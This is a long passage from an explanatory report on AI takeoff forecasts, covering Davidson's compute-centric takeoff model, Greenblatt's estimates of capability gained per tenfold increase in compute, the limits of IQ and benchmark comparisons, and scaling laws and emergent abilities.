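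This version overstates how much automation can raise output, because it lets unlimited AI work on some tasks make up for a shortage of people on the others. The full model limits that substitution. If AI takes over half the tasks, people can concentrate on the other half and output doubles. If AI also does a practically unlimited amount of its half, output can rise to at most eight times its old level, because the human half limits it. In general, automating a share f of tasks multiplies output by between 1/(1−f) and 1/(1−f)³. At f = 0.75 the range is 4 to 64. Davidson based the exponent of 3 on economic evidence that he calls only weakly relevant.

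*Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out the complete model, which uses three equations of this kind, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. The equations feed into each other because better AI automates more tasks, which raises output and speeds up research. The extra output then funds the next AI, and the research improves it.

A simple calculation shows how much this feedback matters. Let x be the share of tasks that people still do, and suppose that progress speeds up in proportion to 1/x. Without this feedback, going from x = 0.8 to x = 0 at a speed of 1 takes 0.8 units of time. With it, the time is the area under the line x between 0 and 0.8, which is 0.8²/2, or 0.32. Takeoff is therefore 2.5 times as fast, the same ratio that Davidson found in his simulations. The calculation assumes that each OOM automates an equal share of tasks. If the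 hardest tasks took far more OOMs than the easy ones, more of the OOMs would fall near the end, where progress is fastest, so the feedback would shorten takeoff by a larger proportion, but the total gap in OOMs would also be wider.

### From eight years to three

Davidson reaches his headline figure of three years through a series of adjustments. If developers used their AI systems only for demonstrations, human investment alone would increase effective compute by about 0.5 OOMs a year on average, so takeoff across a gap of 4 OOMs would last eight years. Modelling the delays and bottlenecks in human investment more carefully lengthens this estimate to about 12 years, and including AI's help with research and economic growth then shortens it to five.

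The remaining reduction comes from treating the inputs as uncertain. Epoch AI coded the model and ran 10,000 simulations, drawing every parameter at random in each. *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, also by Epoch AI, describes a website where anyone can change the inputs. For most parameters, half the draws fell between the conservative value and the best guess, and half between the best guess and the aggressive value. Davidson rejected combinations that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. This ruled out many cases where human-level AI needed little compute and the gap was wide, so the median gap fell from 4 OOMs to 3.3 and the median takeoff to about four years. Allowing for AI research to be easier to automate than other work shortened the median takeoff to about three years.

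The table gives the results in years, for cases where full automation arrives before 2100.

| Estimate | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations, all cognitive tasks | 0.8 | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Simulations, tasks in AI research only | 1.6 | 4.3 | 14.6 |
| Simulations, cheaper human-level AI | 0.5 | 1.7 | 6.1 |
| Davidson's own view, all cognitive tasks | 0.3 | 3 | 20 |

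"AI research" here covers both hardware and software. Takeoff in AI research is longer because it starts earlier. By the time AI could do 20% of the economy's tasks, it may already be doing most of the research. In the third row, the median compute needed for human-level AI is 10³¹ FLOP instead of about 10³⁶. That change alone also moves the median date of full automation from 2043 to 2033. Another run, in *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, gives a median date of 2045 and a median takeoff of 3.6 years.

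Davidson's own range is wider than the simulated range at both ends. He added about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year, mainly because AI might improve in a sudden jump. He also generally expected takeoff to last about 30% longer, because companies need time to gather data, deploy AI and move staff to new work. Together, these adjustments leave the median at three years.

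When Davidson varied one parameter at a time, the compute needed for human-level AI affected takeoff speed most, followed by the gap. Next came how well research speeds up when more people work on it at once, and how much progress each doubling of software research produces. If the compute needed for full automation stays the same, a wider gap makes takeoff last longer but end sooner, because AI reaches 20% automation earlier and so starts helping with research earlier.

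### Objections and replies

The most detailed criticism comes from *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, an outside reader's answers to a questionnaire about the report. The reviewer thought the report was close to the best this kind of analysis can do, but compared it to forecasting the industrial revolution in 1750 without knowing about electricity or aircraft. The equations contain many specific assumptions about how research, compute and automation interact, and the reviewer said any of them "could just be completely off".

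The reviewer objected mainly to the evidence for the gap. A task can be hard for people, hard for machines, or both, and AI has to cover the whole range. Evidence from brain size covers only the human side, so it gives only a minimum for the gap. If one argument shows that the gap is at least 2 OOMs and another shows that it is at least 5, then the gap is at least 5, but Davidson's method would give something in between. The objection seems correct, and it suggests that 4 OOMs is too low. The *Takeoff speeds report* uses Moravec's landscape, which the reviewer also recommended, and acknowledges that evidence from one domain underestimates the gap, but Davidson still lets the low figures reduce his best guess.

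A second objection is that a single efficiency multiplier can't represent savings that grow with scale. The reviewer pointed to a 2021 comparison of transformers, the design behind modern language models, with an older design called the LSTM. As compute grew, errors fell faster for transformers (with an exponent of 0.197) than for LSTMs (0.167). The ratio of these exponents is 1.18, so each additional OOM of compute reduced a transformer's errors as much as 1.18 OOMs reduced an LSTM's. Between 10²⁴ and 10³⁶ FLOP, the transformer's advantage would grow by a factor of 10^(12 × 0.18), or about 150. If later algorithms behave the same way, Davidson's model understates progress by more at each step, though one comparison can't establish that they do.

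The reviewer also wanted the model to let AI think for longer in place of extra training. Davidson had left this out of the standard settings, although he estimated that it would bring full automation forward by about five years. Reasoning models have since made this omission look serious. The reviewer expected a faster takeoff than Davidson did, because new techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting might bring sudden gains that no efficiency multiplier can represent. Without such gains, and if the model's basic structure was right, takeoff would be slower than Davidson predicted, because the gap was probably wider. To test this structure, the reviewer suggested starting the model in 2012 and comparing its output with what happened over the next ten years.

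A blogger who examined the model in 2023 was more impressed, mainly because it turned old arguments about bottlenecks into numbers that people could change. He noted that each of the dozens of parameters was at best an educated guess, and suspected that forecasters adjust such guesses until the date looks reasonable. Changing the inputs easily moved the date of human-level AI, but the burst of progress near the end was much harder to remove. It disappeared if he assumed that extra researchers were almost useless or that bottlenecks were almost total, and also under the full set of conservative values. The model therefore gives stronger support for the claim that progress speeds up than for the estimate of three years.

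He also thought the model's wake-up date, around 2034, was far too late. The investment figures for 2025 have since proved him right.

Some researchers reject the assumption that the range of tasks AI can do grows smoothly with compute. They argue that human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, yet humans build rockets, so AI might also cross a threshold and improve enormously within months. Davidson replied that this is a single example, and that evolution works differently from a research programme. He treated it as modest evidence for a jump, and put the chance of a substantial jump around the human level at about 6%. When the blogger asked why progress in the model eventually levels off, Davidson said that hardware and software approach their physical limits, and that he had left out robots that could build more robots and chips.

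### What later models kept

One later update kept Davidson's equations but replaced his inputs. Effective compute had been growing about 12-fold a year (1.1 OOMs), compared with about 2.5-fold (0.4 OOMs) in the original model. Using the faster growth rate and new estimates of how much research AI could already automate moved the predicted date of full automation from the 2040s to around 2030. At 1.1 OOMs a year, human effort alone would cross a gap of 4 OOMs in less than four years. If effective compute keeps growing at this rate, takeoff could therefore match Davidson's median length without much speedup from AI.

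*GATE* kept more of the economics of Davidson's model. It also has hardware and software research with diminishing returns, and an adjustable requirement for full automation. It adds costs for quickly expanding chip supplies and other capital, which addresses some of the delays that Davidson handled by judgement. Epoch AI, which built GATE, warns that its numbers are much less reliable than its general lessons about how automation affects the economy.

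Forecasters who focus on AI companies have mostly dropped the 20% and 100% milestones. The AI Futures and METR forecasts instead use stages of AI research, which are easier to recognise than the automation of a fifth of all cognitive work. Davidson's later work also concentrates on the software feedback loop, where wider economic growth hardly matters.

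## How much intelligence does a tenfold increase in compute buy?

Estimates of b, the gain per order of magnitude, range from under 1 SD to about 6. At 1 SD per OOM, the AI in the toy case took a little over four years to go from the median professional to the best. At 6 SD, it would take about eight months. Training a series of models that differ only in compute and ranking each one among people would measure b directly. Forecasters have instead estimated it from exam results, programming contests, the board game Go and the sizes of human brains.

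### Six orders of magnitude, two ways

Ryan Greenblatt's figure of 1.2 SDs per OOM, from his essay for Redwood Research, covers only one of three improvements. Better algorithms can make a model cheaper to run, faster or smarter, and he guesses that a company could get some of each. For every OOM of effective compute, it could run three times as many copies, and each copy would be 1.25 times as fast and also better at its job. He describes the gain in quality as either 1.2 SDs or a 20-fold rise in rank among human professionals, which would take an AI from the level of the 2,000th-best software engineer to that of the 100th-best.

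The package applies to effective compute gained from better algorithms. Training a bigger model on ten times as many chips wouldn't make it cheaper to run. Greenblatt also thinks a company that cared only about quality would get 1.3 or 1.4 SDs per OOM, only slightly more than 1.2, because many discoveries cut costs without making a model smarter.

His worked example assumes 6 OOMs, his median guess for the first year after AI takes over all of a company's AI research. The company starts with 20,000 copies working at 50 times human speed. He gets that speed by multiplying 3 for working around the clock, 5 for faster thinking, 2 for better coordination, and 2 for handing easy work to cheaper models, then rounding 60 down to 50. Each copy is about as good as the 10th-best AI researcher in the world, or the 100th-best person in another research field.

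| | At the start | After 6 OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | 20,000 | 20 million |
| Speed, compared with a person | 50 times | 200 times |
| Equivalent human workers | 1 million | 4 billion |
| Quality in most research fields, by rank | 100th best | best of a million Earths |
| Quality in most research fields, by SDs | 1 SD below the best | about 6 SDs above the best |

Once an AI is the best in its field, it can't rise any further in the ranking, so Greenblatt counts being as good as the best person on ten Earths as another tenfold improvement in rank. Six OOMs of compute improve rank by a factor of 20⁶, or 64 million, which is nearly 8 OOMs of rank. For an AI that starts in 100th place, the first two OOMs of rank take it to first place, and the rest make it about as good as the best person on a million Earths.

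The same 6 OOMs add 7.2 SDs. The AI ends up about 6 SDs above the best person in a profession of two million, or 11 above the profession's median. If ability followed a bell curve that far out, somebody that good would turn up once in roughly 3×10²¹ Earths. The best person on a million Earths would be only about 7 SDs above the median, 2 SDs better than the best person on ours.

The results are so far apart because a bell curve thins out increasingly fast. Moving from the median to 1 SD above it cuts the number of people ahead by a factor of 3, while moving from 5 SDs to 6 cuts it by a factor of 290. A gain of 1.2 SDs matches a roughly 20-fold improvement in rank only for someone moving from about the top 7% of a profession to the top 0.3%. For someone starting at 4 SDs, it matches an improvement of about 300-fold. If x is the number of OOMs added and k is a constant, the share of people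 who are still better falls as 10^(−kx) in the rank version and roughly as 10^(−(kx)²) in the SD version. The two formulas give similar answers when kx is near 1 but very different ones when it is large.

Greenblatt prefers SDs, though he suspects that they imply progress that is too fast near the top of the human range. He objects to rank because it implies progress that is too slow above that range. He estimates that the best Go program developers could make today with 10²⁵ FLOP would be 3 to 8 OOMs beyond the point where programs began to beat the best human, and he thinks it would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths. If rank improves 20-fold per OOM, matching that player would take 6.9 OOMs beyond that point, which is near the top of his range. The example is persuasive about Go, but his prediction about the match can't be tested.

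He acknowledges that the SD version has its own oddity. Human variation probably ends around 7 to 9 SDs above the median, because skull size and metabolism have limits, so nobody could be 11 SDs above it, however large the population. Above the human range, an SD is a unit of some assumed quantity underlying human ability, rather than a measure of how people vary.

### Exams and contests

The most direct evidence comes from tests that both AI models and people have taken. Greenblatt converted the exam percentiles of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 into SDs and compared them. GPT-4 scored higher by 0.5 SDs on the SAT, 1.0 on the quantitative GRE, 1.2 on the LSAT, 1.4 on the verbal GRE and 1.9 on AP calculus, an average of 1.2. He estimates that GPT-4 had 1 to 1.5 OOMs more effective compute, which implies a gain of 0.8 to 1.2 SDs per OOM. He puts it at about 1, with big error bars. Relying on a single test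 could give anything from 0.3 (the SAT, assuming 1.5 OOMs) to 1.9 (AP calculus, assuming 1 OOM). GPT-4 was also close to the maximum score on the verbal GRE, so its real lead there may be larger.

OpenAI's reasoning models showed a similar gain per tenfold increase in compute. On Codeforces, a programming contest site, and on the AIME mathematics competition, o1 was about 1 SD better than o1-preview, and o3 was about 1 SD better than o1. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, and Greenblatt thinks the increase from o1-preview to o1 was probably about tenfold too. He adds that the roughly equal gains fit the SD version better than the rank version.

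These tenfold steps count only reinforcement learning compute, though, and one reader of the essay objected that this is only part of training. Suppose o3's reinforcement learning used as much compute as its pretraining. If each step was tenfold, reinforcement learning would have used 10% as much compute as pretraining for o1 and 1% for o1-preview. Total training compute would then have only doubled from o1-preview to o3, so a gain of 2 SDs over 0.3 OOMs would imply more than 6 SDs per OOM. Greenblatt replied that reinforcement learning drives most of the improvement on contest problems, so counting it alone should underestimate b only mildly. That is reasonable for contests, but it also means that the estimate may not carry over to work that has no answer key to train against.

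Another reader did the same conversion with a virology test that ranks models against human experts by percentile. The best models rose from the 43rd percentile with GPT-4 Turbo to the 94th with o3 in April 2025, or about 0.9 SDs a year. If effective compute was growing by 1 to 1.2 OOMs a year, that is 0.75 to 0.9 SDs per OOM. The test compares models with working experts, who are closer than exam candidates to the professionals in a takeoff forecast.

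### Brains

People with larger brains score slightly higher on IQ tests. By Greenblatt's figures, 1 SD of brain size is about 12% of volume and goes with about 0.3 SDs of IQ. Making a brain ten times larger takes about 20 increases of 12%, which would add about 20 × 0.3 = 6 SDs. If training compute is proportional to brain size, b is about 6 SDs per tenfold increase in compute.

Greenblatt gets 3 SDs per tenfold increase in compute if, as Davidson assumed, a larger network also needs more training data, so that ten times the compute corresponds to only about 3.2 times the brain size. Davidson's own figure was 3.7 SDs because he used slightly different data. Greenblatt also considers the possibility that larger brains have more synapses per unit of volume, which gives values from 3 to 5 SDs.

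*Scaling laws vs individual differences* (2022) raises a puzzle about all such comparisons. A model's error falls by a constant amount only when its size or its data grows by a constant factor. Human brains differ in size by less than a factor of two, which under the same rule is too little to explain how much people differ in intelligence, so most of that difference must come from something other than size. Greenblatt's correlation of 0.3 is consistent with this, since it accounts for only about 9% of the variation in IQ.

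A weak correlation can still reflect a real effect of size, but some of it probably reflects other causes. A commenter on *Scaling laws vs individual differences* listed the insulation of nerve fibres, how well mitochondria work, general health and the number of harmful mutations a person carries. Greenblatt mentions ageing, which shrinks the brain and also lowers IQ in other ways. If one cause makes a brain both larger and better, the whole improvement is attributed to size and b comes out too high. Greenblatt also says 6 might be too low, because a larger brain gets no extra data, whereas developers can give a larger model as much as it needs.

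The more serious problem is that the data on human brains span only a factor of two, or 0.3 orders of magnitude (OOMs). Using them to forecast a gain of 6 OOMs extends the line to 20 times the length of the data.

### Go

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself. Greenblatt read its progress from a published graph of its Elo rating, a scale on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, its rating rose from 2,400, about the level of the 1,000th-best human player, to 4,000, somewhat above the best human's. That is a gain of about 1.9 SDs for a little less than three times the compute, or around 4 SDs per OOM.

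He lowers this to between 2 and 4 for three reasons. Comparing results within one training run can make progress look faster than it is, because a half-trained network differs from a smaller, fully trained one. The final version of AlphaGo Zero was larger and seems to have needed more compute to reach the same two ratings. He also believes that the original AlphaGo, which began by imitating human games, moved through the human range much more slowly.

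AlphaGo Zero also searches through possible moves while it plays. Greenblatt thinks the gain might be closer to 1 SD per OOM without that search. This complicates the comparison with language models, which can also use extra thinking time, because nobody has established how closely that resembles search in Go. Go also has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can easily play itself millions of times, whereas most research offers no comparable way to practice.

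### Why 1.2, and why it might not stay there

The language model results suggest a gain of about 1 SD per OOM or slightly less. Greenblatt gives this evidence the most weight, but the evidence from brains and Go raises his estimate to 1.2. That estimate applies to AI that can already do AI research. He thinks b is probably considerably lower for today's models, and he expects it to move towards the human-brain figure once AI is well past human level.

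That expectation conflicts with the log-linear assumption that b is constant. If b rose from 1 to 3 as AI improved, progress would triple in speed even if effective compute kept growing at the same rate. A forecaster who measured b on today's models and extended the line would then predict a takeoff that was far too slow.

Greenblatt also tries a method that doesn't use compute. Suppose AI takes two years to go from the level of a median employee at an AI company to that of its best few researchers, and then makes five years' worth of progress in one year. That progress would cover the same gap 2.5 times. If the gap is 3 SDs, the gain is 7.5 SDs, close to the 7.2 from the SD version. This agreement is weak evidence because he chose the two years as an illustration, and with three years the gain would be 5 SDs. The method will be more useful when a measured time can replace the guess.

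### Fifty IQ points

In 2026, a forecaster estimated a much higher gain, about 50 IQ points (3.3 standard deviations on most IQ scales) per tenfold increase in compute, by comparing how quickly AI models and people go from failing a test to passing it.

The argument uses item response theory, the statistical method behind many modern IQ tests. It gives each person an ability x and each question a difficulty d, and sets the probability of a correct answer at

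P = 1 / (1 + e^(d − x))

As ability rises, P, the chance of success, follows an S-shaped curve from near 0 to near 1. The forecaster estimates that on a typical question, people's chance of success rises from 10% to 90% over about 50 IQ points, though it can take anywhere from 25 to more than 70. AI models follow a similar curve on a typical benchmark as their effective compute grows, rising from 10% to 90% over about 1 OOM (a tenfold increase), with a range of 0.5 to 2. If both curves reflect the same gain in ability, 1 OOM equals 50 IQ points, though the forecaster allows for anything from 25 to 100.

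The human curve is for a single question, while the AI curve is for a benchmark of hundreds of questions chosen by its designers. They include hard questions so that the benchmark stays useful for longer, and they don't publish benchmarks that current models can already pass. One critic argued that benchmark curves would look much the same however fast AI was improving. If designers respond to faster progress with harder benchmarks, the width of the curve in OOMs partly reflects their choice of questions.

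The one direct check the forecaster knew of was TrackingAI, a project that gives models an IQ test whose questions aren't online, to reduce the chance that the answers were in their training data. The best score rose from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 in the first half of 2026, or 15 to 20 points a year. The forecaster assumes 1 OOM a year, so that is 15 to 20 points per OOM. This is below the proposed range and very close to Greenblatt's 1.2 SDs, or 18 points.

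The forecaster calls the TrackingAI figure a lower bound because AI abilities are uneven. A model finds some questions much easier than a person with the same overall score would, and others much harder, so its total rises slowly even if it goes quickly from failing to passing each kind of question. That may well be true, but the slower rate seems to be the relevant one for the length of a takeoff, because a job resembles the whole test more than it resembles one question. A researcher who can't do a fifth of the work needs help.

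A comparison of two models from one company also supports the lower figure. On the same test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scores 130 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 scores 113. Opus costs about 2.5 times as much per token. If price is proportional to network size, and training compute grows with the square of size, Opus took about 6 times as much training compute, or 0.8 OOMs. At 50 points per OOM, Opus should lead by 40 points, but it leads by only 17. The forecaster considers this only weak evidence, because companies often train their small models on the output of larger ones, which could make Sonnet cleverer than expected for its size.

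Under the proposal, each OOM adds 50 IQ points, so going from IQ 100 to IQ 1000 would take 18 OOMs, or nearly two decades at recent growth rates. The forecaster doubts that 18 OOMs are available. Conventional chips might have about 5 left before they reach the minimum energy that physics allows for erasing a bit, and better algorithms might supply another 5. The remaining 8 would have to come from more hardware and electricity, and data centres already use around 1% of the world's power. Training data would also have to grow by 9 OOMs. The forecaster therefore expects roughly IQ 300 to 500 in the early 2030s, unless AI greatly speeds up its own development.

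The number of OOMs needed is very sensitive to b, the points gained per OOM. Gaining 900 points takes 9 OOMs at 100 points per OOM, 36 at 25, and 50 at Greenblatt's 18.

### The estimates side by side

The last two columns of the table are calculated using 15 IQ points per SD and, for the two tests measured by date, growth of 1 to 1.2 OOMs a year.

| Evidence | Estimate per OOM, or per year where stated | SDs per OOM | SDs from 6 OOMs |
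|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, rank version | 20-fold rise in rank | about 0.5 near the top | about 3 |
| Greenblatt, SD version | 1.2 SDs | 1.2 | 7.2 |
| Exams, GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | about 1 SD | 1 | 6 |
| Contests, o1-preview to o3 | about 1 SD | 1 | 6 |
| Virology test | 0.9 SDs a year | 0.75 to 0.9 | 4.5 to 5.4 |
| TrackingAI | 15 to 20 IQ points a year | 0.8 to 1.3 | 5 to 8 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 2 to 4 SDs | 2 to 4 | 12 to 24 |
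| Brain size, Greenblatt | 3 to 6 SDs | 3 to 6 | 18 to 36 |
| Brain size, Davidson | 55 IQ points | 3.7 | 22 |
| Width of test curves | 50 IQ points (25 to 100) | 3.3 (1.7 to 6.7) | 20 (10 to 40) |

The estimates that compare language models with people on the same test are all close to 1 SD per OOM, while those above 2 all depend on an analogy with something else. A forecaster who wants one number for current models should probably start from 1. However, companies train their models to do well on exams and contests, so scores on all these tests may rise faster than the ability to do a job. Ho, Denain and colleagues avoid part of this problem by fitting a slope to model families in which only compute changed, but a point on their scale has no fixed relation to differences between people.

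The table also mixes populations. An SD among LSAT takers differs from an SD among virologists or in the general public. Greenblatt calls his mixture messy but thinks it matters less than the other errors.

### Does a standard deviation mean the same thing for a machine?

IQ tests work because human abilities tend to go together. Someone who is good at one kind of reasoning is usually good at others, so a single score can predict a lot about a person's abilities. Benchmarks show a similar pattern among AI models. But Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that the two patterns match poorly. As an illustration, he imagines a bat scientist who finds that humans have astonishing vision but atrocious biosonar. On his view, IQ tests and AI benchmarks would each be less informative about the group they weren't designed for.

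An exam percentile is therefore weaker evidence of other abilities for a machine than for a person. Someone who beats 90% of candidates on a law exam can almost certainly also follow a long conversation and notice when a client is confused. GPT-4's same score was evidence only of how well it could do on the exam. This may be why GPT-4's gain over GPT-3.5 was nearly four times as large in calculus as on the SAT.

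Even a person's IQ would have no clear meaning far above the human range. To build the usual scales, psychologists test a sample of people, rank them and assign scores that form a bell curve. They have good data up to about IQ 145, which roughly one person in 700 reaches. Only about one person in 10⁴⁰ would have an IQ of 300, and no sample could be that large. The forecaster behind the 50-point figure later conceded that the analogy with IQ was unjustified, because the most widely used IQ scales have no built-in connection to the S-shaped curves of item response theory.

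The last difficulty also applies inside the human range. Forecasters often plot benchmark scores over time and do arithmetic on them to look for speed-ups, a practice that *AI benchmarking has a Y axis problem* criticises. The arithmetic makes sense only if equal distances on the axis represent equal differences in ability, and Lewis argues that no measure of AI ability has this property. The step from IQ 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 only because psychologists defined the scale that way. In item response theory, the choice of an S-shaped curve determines which steps count as equal, and other curves can fit the data about as well.

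Greenblatt's two versions show how much the shape of AI progress depends on the unit used to measure it. If an AI gains exactly 1.2 SDs with each OOM of compute, its progress is a straight line when plotted in SDs. The same progress curves upwards when plotted in OOMs of rank, because the first OOM of compute above the median improves the AI's rank 4-fold and the fifth improves it 800-fold. The choice of unit also matters for METR's time horizons, which rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 for Opus 4.6. That increase was 1.3 doublings in a steady trend, but as Lewis points out, it was larger in minutes than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5.

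Those who favour a logarithmic scale can fairly point out that AI's progress so far rules out a scale proportional to compute. Effective compute has grown by about 5 OOMs in five years, so on a proportional scale AI would have become 100,000 times more intelligent. Nobody who has used the models would describe it that way, and steady improvement is a much better description. But this doesn't settle the choice between SDs and OOMs of rank, which both rise steadily, or nearly so, over the range that AI has covered so far and diverge in the range that a takeoff forecast is about.

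A forecaster can avoid some of this by counting the OOMs between two observable AI capabilities. If models matched the median researcher at one level of effective compute and the best researcher at 3 OOMs more, the distance would be 3 OOMs, however many SDs that is. The forecaster needs SDs only above the level of the best human, where there are no more people to compare with. Greenblatt suggests looking at how much more the best people achieve than the merely good ones. In AI research the difference is large, so he doesn't expect extra ability to stop helping right at the human limit, though he thinks it might six SDs beyond that.

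## Do scaling laws support a straight line?

Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to the results of many training runs, that relate a model's prediction error to its size, training data and compute. They are the best evidence that more compute improves AI predictably, so they are a natural place to look for support for the log-linear assumption. Prediction error does fall very regularly as compute grows, but the laws don't cover how lower prediction error translates into intelligence.

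### What the laws measure

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text. At each position, it divides probability among all possible tokens. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A loss of 3 means the model gave the right token a probability of about 5%, and a loss of 2 means about 14%. The loss in a scaling law is an average over a large amount of text.

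In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. When model size suited the budget and data was plentiful, loss was proportional to C^(−0.050), where C is compute, so each tenfold increase in compute cut loss by about 11%. This relation held across eight orders of magnitude. They saw no sign of the trend bending, but noted that it must flatten before loss reaches zero. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would sometimes guess the next word wrong.

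Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, included this floor in their formula. They trained more than 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters and fitted

L = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. L₀ (E in the original paper) is the loss that a perfect predictor would still have. The second term is the extra loss from using a model of limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited training data. These two terms make up the reducible loss, which more compute can remove. The published constants are L₀ = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

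Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a larger model and more data. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended spending a tenfold increase in compute on a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow about equally, by a factor of 3.2. They traced much of the difference to the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each training step. The earlier study had used the same learning rate schedule for runs of every length, which made training on less data look worse than it was.

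Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher and had a quarter of the parameters, but it scored over 7 percentage points higher on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. Developers had followed a trend that was smooth over many orders of magnitude and still built models that were too big for their data. GPT-3 had fewer than 2 training tokens per parameter, compared with Chinchilla's 20.

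### Ten times the compute

The table puts Chinchilla into the published formula, then gives it ten times the compute, split equally between size and data.

| | Chinchilla | Ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 221 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.4 trillion | 4.4 trillion |
| Floor | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Loss from limited size | 0.083 | 0.056 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.163 | 0.118 |
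| Reducible loss | 0.247 | 0.175 |
| Total loss | 1.94 | 1.86 |

Reducible loss falls by 29%, but total loss falls by less than 4% because most of it is irreducible. More generally, if we minimise L for a given amount of compute C, the best split between model size and data has model size N growing as C^(β/(α+β)). The size term and the reducible loss as a whole then both fall as C^(−αβ/(α+β)). With the published exponents, this is C^(−0.154), so reducible loss falls by 30% for each tenfold increase in compute.

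Those exponents were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published graph, and found that the formula fitted them badly. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which matters when D is in the hundreds of billions. Their fitting program had also stopped too early. The corrected exponents, 0.348 and 0.366, raise the cut in reducible loss to 34% per OOM.

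The early stop also made the results look far too precise. Hoffmann and colleagues had reported an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that determines how fast model size should grow with compute. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would require about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) independently checked the estimate and found an interval over forty times wider, centred on about 0.5, which still supports the advice to scale model size and data equally.

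The corrected fit puts the floor, L₀, at 1.82, which leaves Chinchilla with a reducible loss of 0.157 instead of 0.247. The two fits roughly agree on what share of the remaining error each OOM removes, but the corrected fit leaves over a third less error to remove. Nobody can measure the floor directly, so any estimate of how close models are to perfect prediction depends on the fit.

### Three curves from one law

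Each tenfold increase in compute removes the same proportion of the reducible loss. Whether intelligence then rises in a straight line depends on how it relates to loss. The table shows the published 30% cut applied at each tenfold increase, with the reducible loss of any starting model set to 100.

| OOMs added | Reducible loss | Fall in this step | Number of 30% cuts | 100 divided by reducible loss |
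|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | | 0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 70 | 30 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 49 | 21 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 35 | 15 | 3 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 24 | 10 | 4 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 17 | 7 | 5 | 5.9 |

If ability rises by a fixed amount for each point of loss removed, each OOM helps less than the one before. If it rises by a fixed amount for each 30% cut in reducible loss, b is constant and the log-linear assumption holds. If ability is inversely proportional to reducible loss, progress accelerates. All three curves fit the scaling law, because they convert the same loss values to ability in different ways. The 5 OOMs in Aschenbrenner's best guess would remove about 83% of the reducible loss, but the formula doesn't show whether the resulting model could do a researcher's job.

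Lower loss should still mean more ability. Almost any intellectual problem can be written as text, so a model that predicts text better has to get better at many things at once. Models also learn easy patterns such as grammar first, so later reductions in loss may come from harder material and be worth more. These are reasons to think that b is positive, and perhaps that it doesn't shrink as fast as the loss does, but not that it is constant.

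### Sudden abilities

Loss can fall smoothly while performance on a task barely changes and then improves sharply. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. The paper collects dozens of examples. GPT-3 models' scores on simple arithmetic stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then rose sharply at about 2×10²² FLOP. On MMLU, models trained with about 10²² FLOP or less did no better than chance, while models trained with 3 to 5×10²³ FLOP did much better.

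A flat line of test scores can be misleading. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given a single example. Its developers suggested that its design or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance with about eight times the compute and without the suggested changes to either.

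Part of the explanation is how people score the tests. Suppose an answer takes ten steps, and a model gets credit only if every step is right. At 50% accuracy per step, it succeeds 0.1% of the time. At 70% it succeeds 2.8% of the time, and at 90% it succeeds 35% of the time. The score seems to jump even though accuracy per step improves steadily. Schaeffer and two co-authors argued in 2023 that many emergent abilities were artefacts of this kind of scoring, or of tests with too few questions to detect small improvements.

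Wei and colleagues had already considered whether scoring explains the jumps. On six tasks with apparent jumps, they found that loss on the correct answers improved even in small models whose scores were near chance. But they also pointed out that jumps occur on classification tasks, which have no intermediate steps to get wrong. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found further evidence against scoring as the full explanation. On certain tasks, performance rose above chance only once pretraining loss fell below a threshold, even when they used continuous measures that give partial credit.

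Where the artefact explanation is right, the underlying skill improves smoothly. This is less helpful for forecasting takeoff, because an employer needs the whole task done. Research has many steps, and an AI that gets each step right a little more often could go from almost useless to useful within one or two OOMs. A forecaster would get little warning from finished projects alone, and couldn't tell from the steps alone when projects would start to succeed.

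### How often do test scores follow?

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) investigated where predictability is lost. They tested five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and measured how closely the result on each question tracked training compute. On ARC Challenge, a science test, they first used the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer among all possible text. Its correlation with compute was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. When they compared the correct answer only with the other options offered, the share of questions above that level fell to 40%. Scoring each answer as right or wrong reduced the share further.

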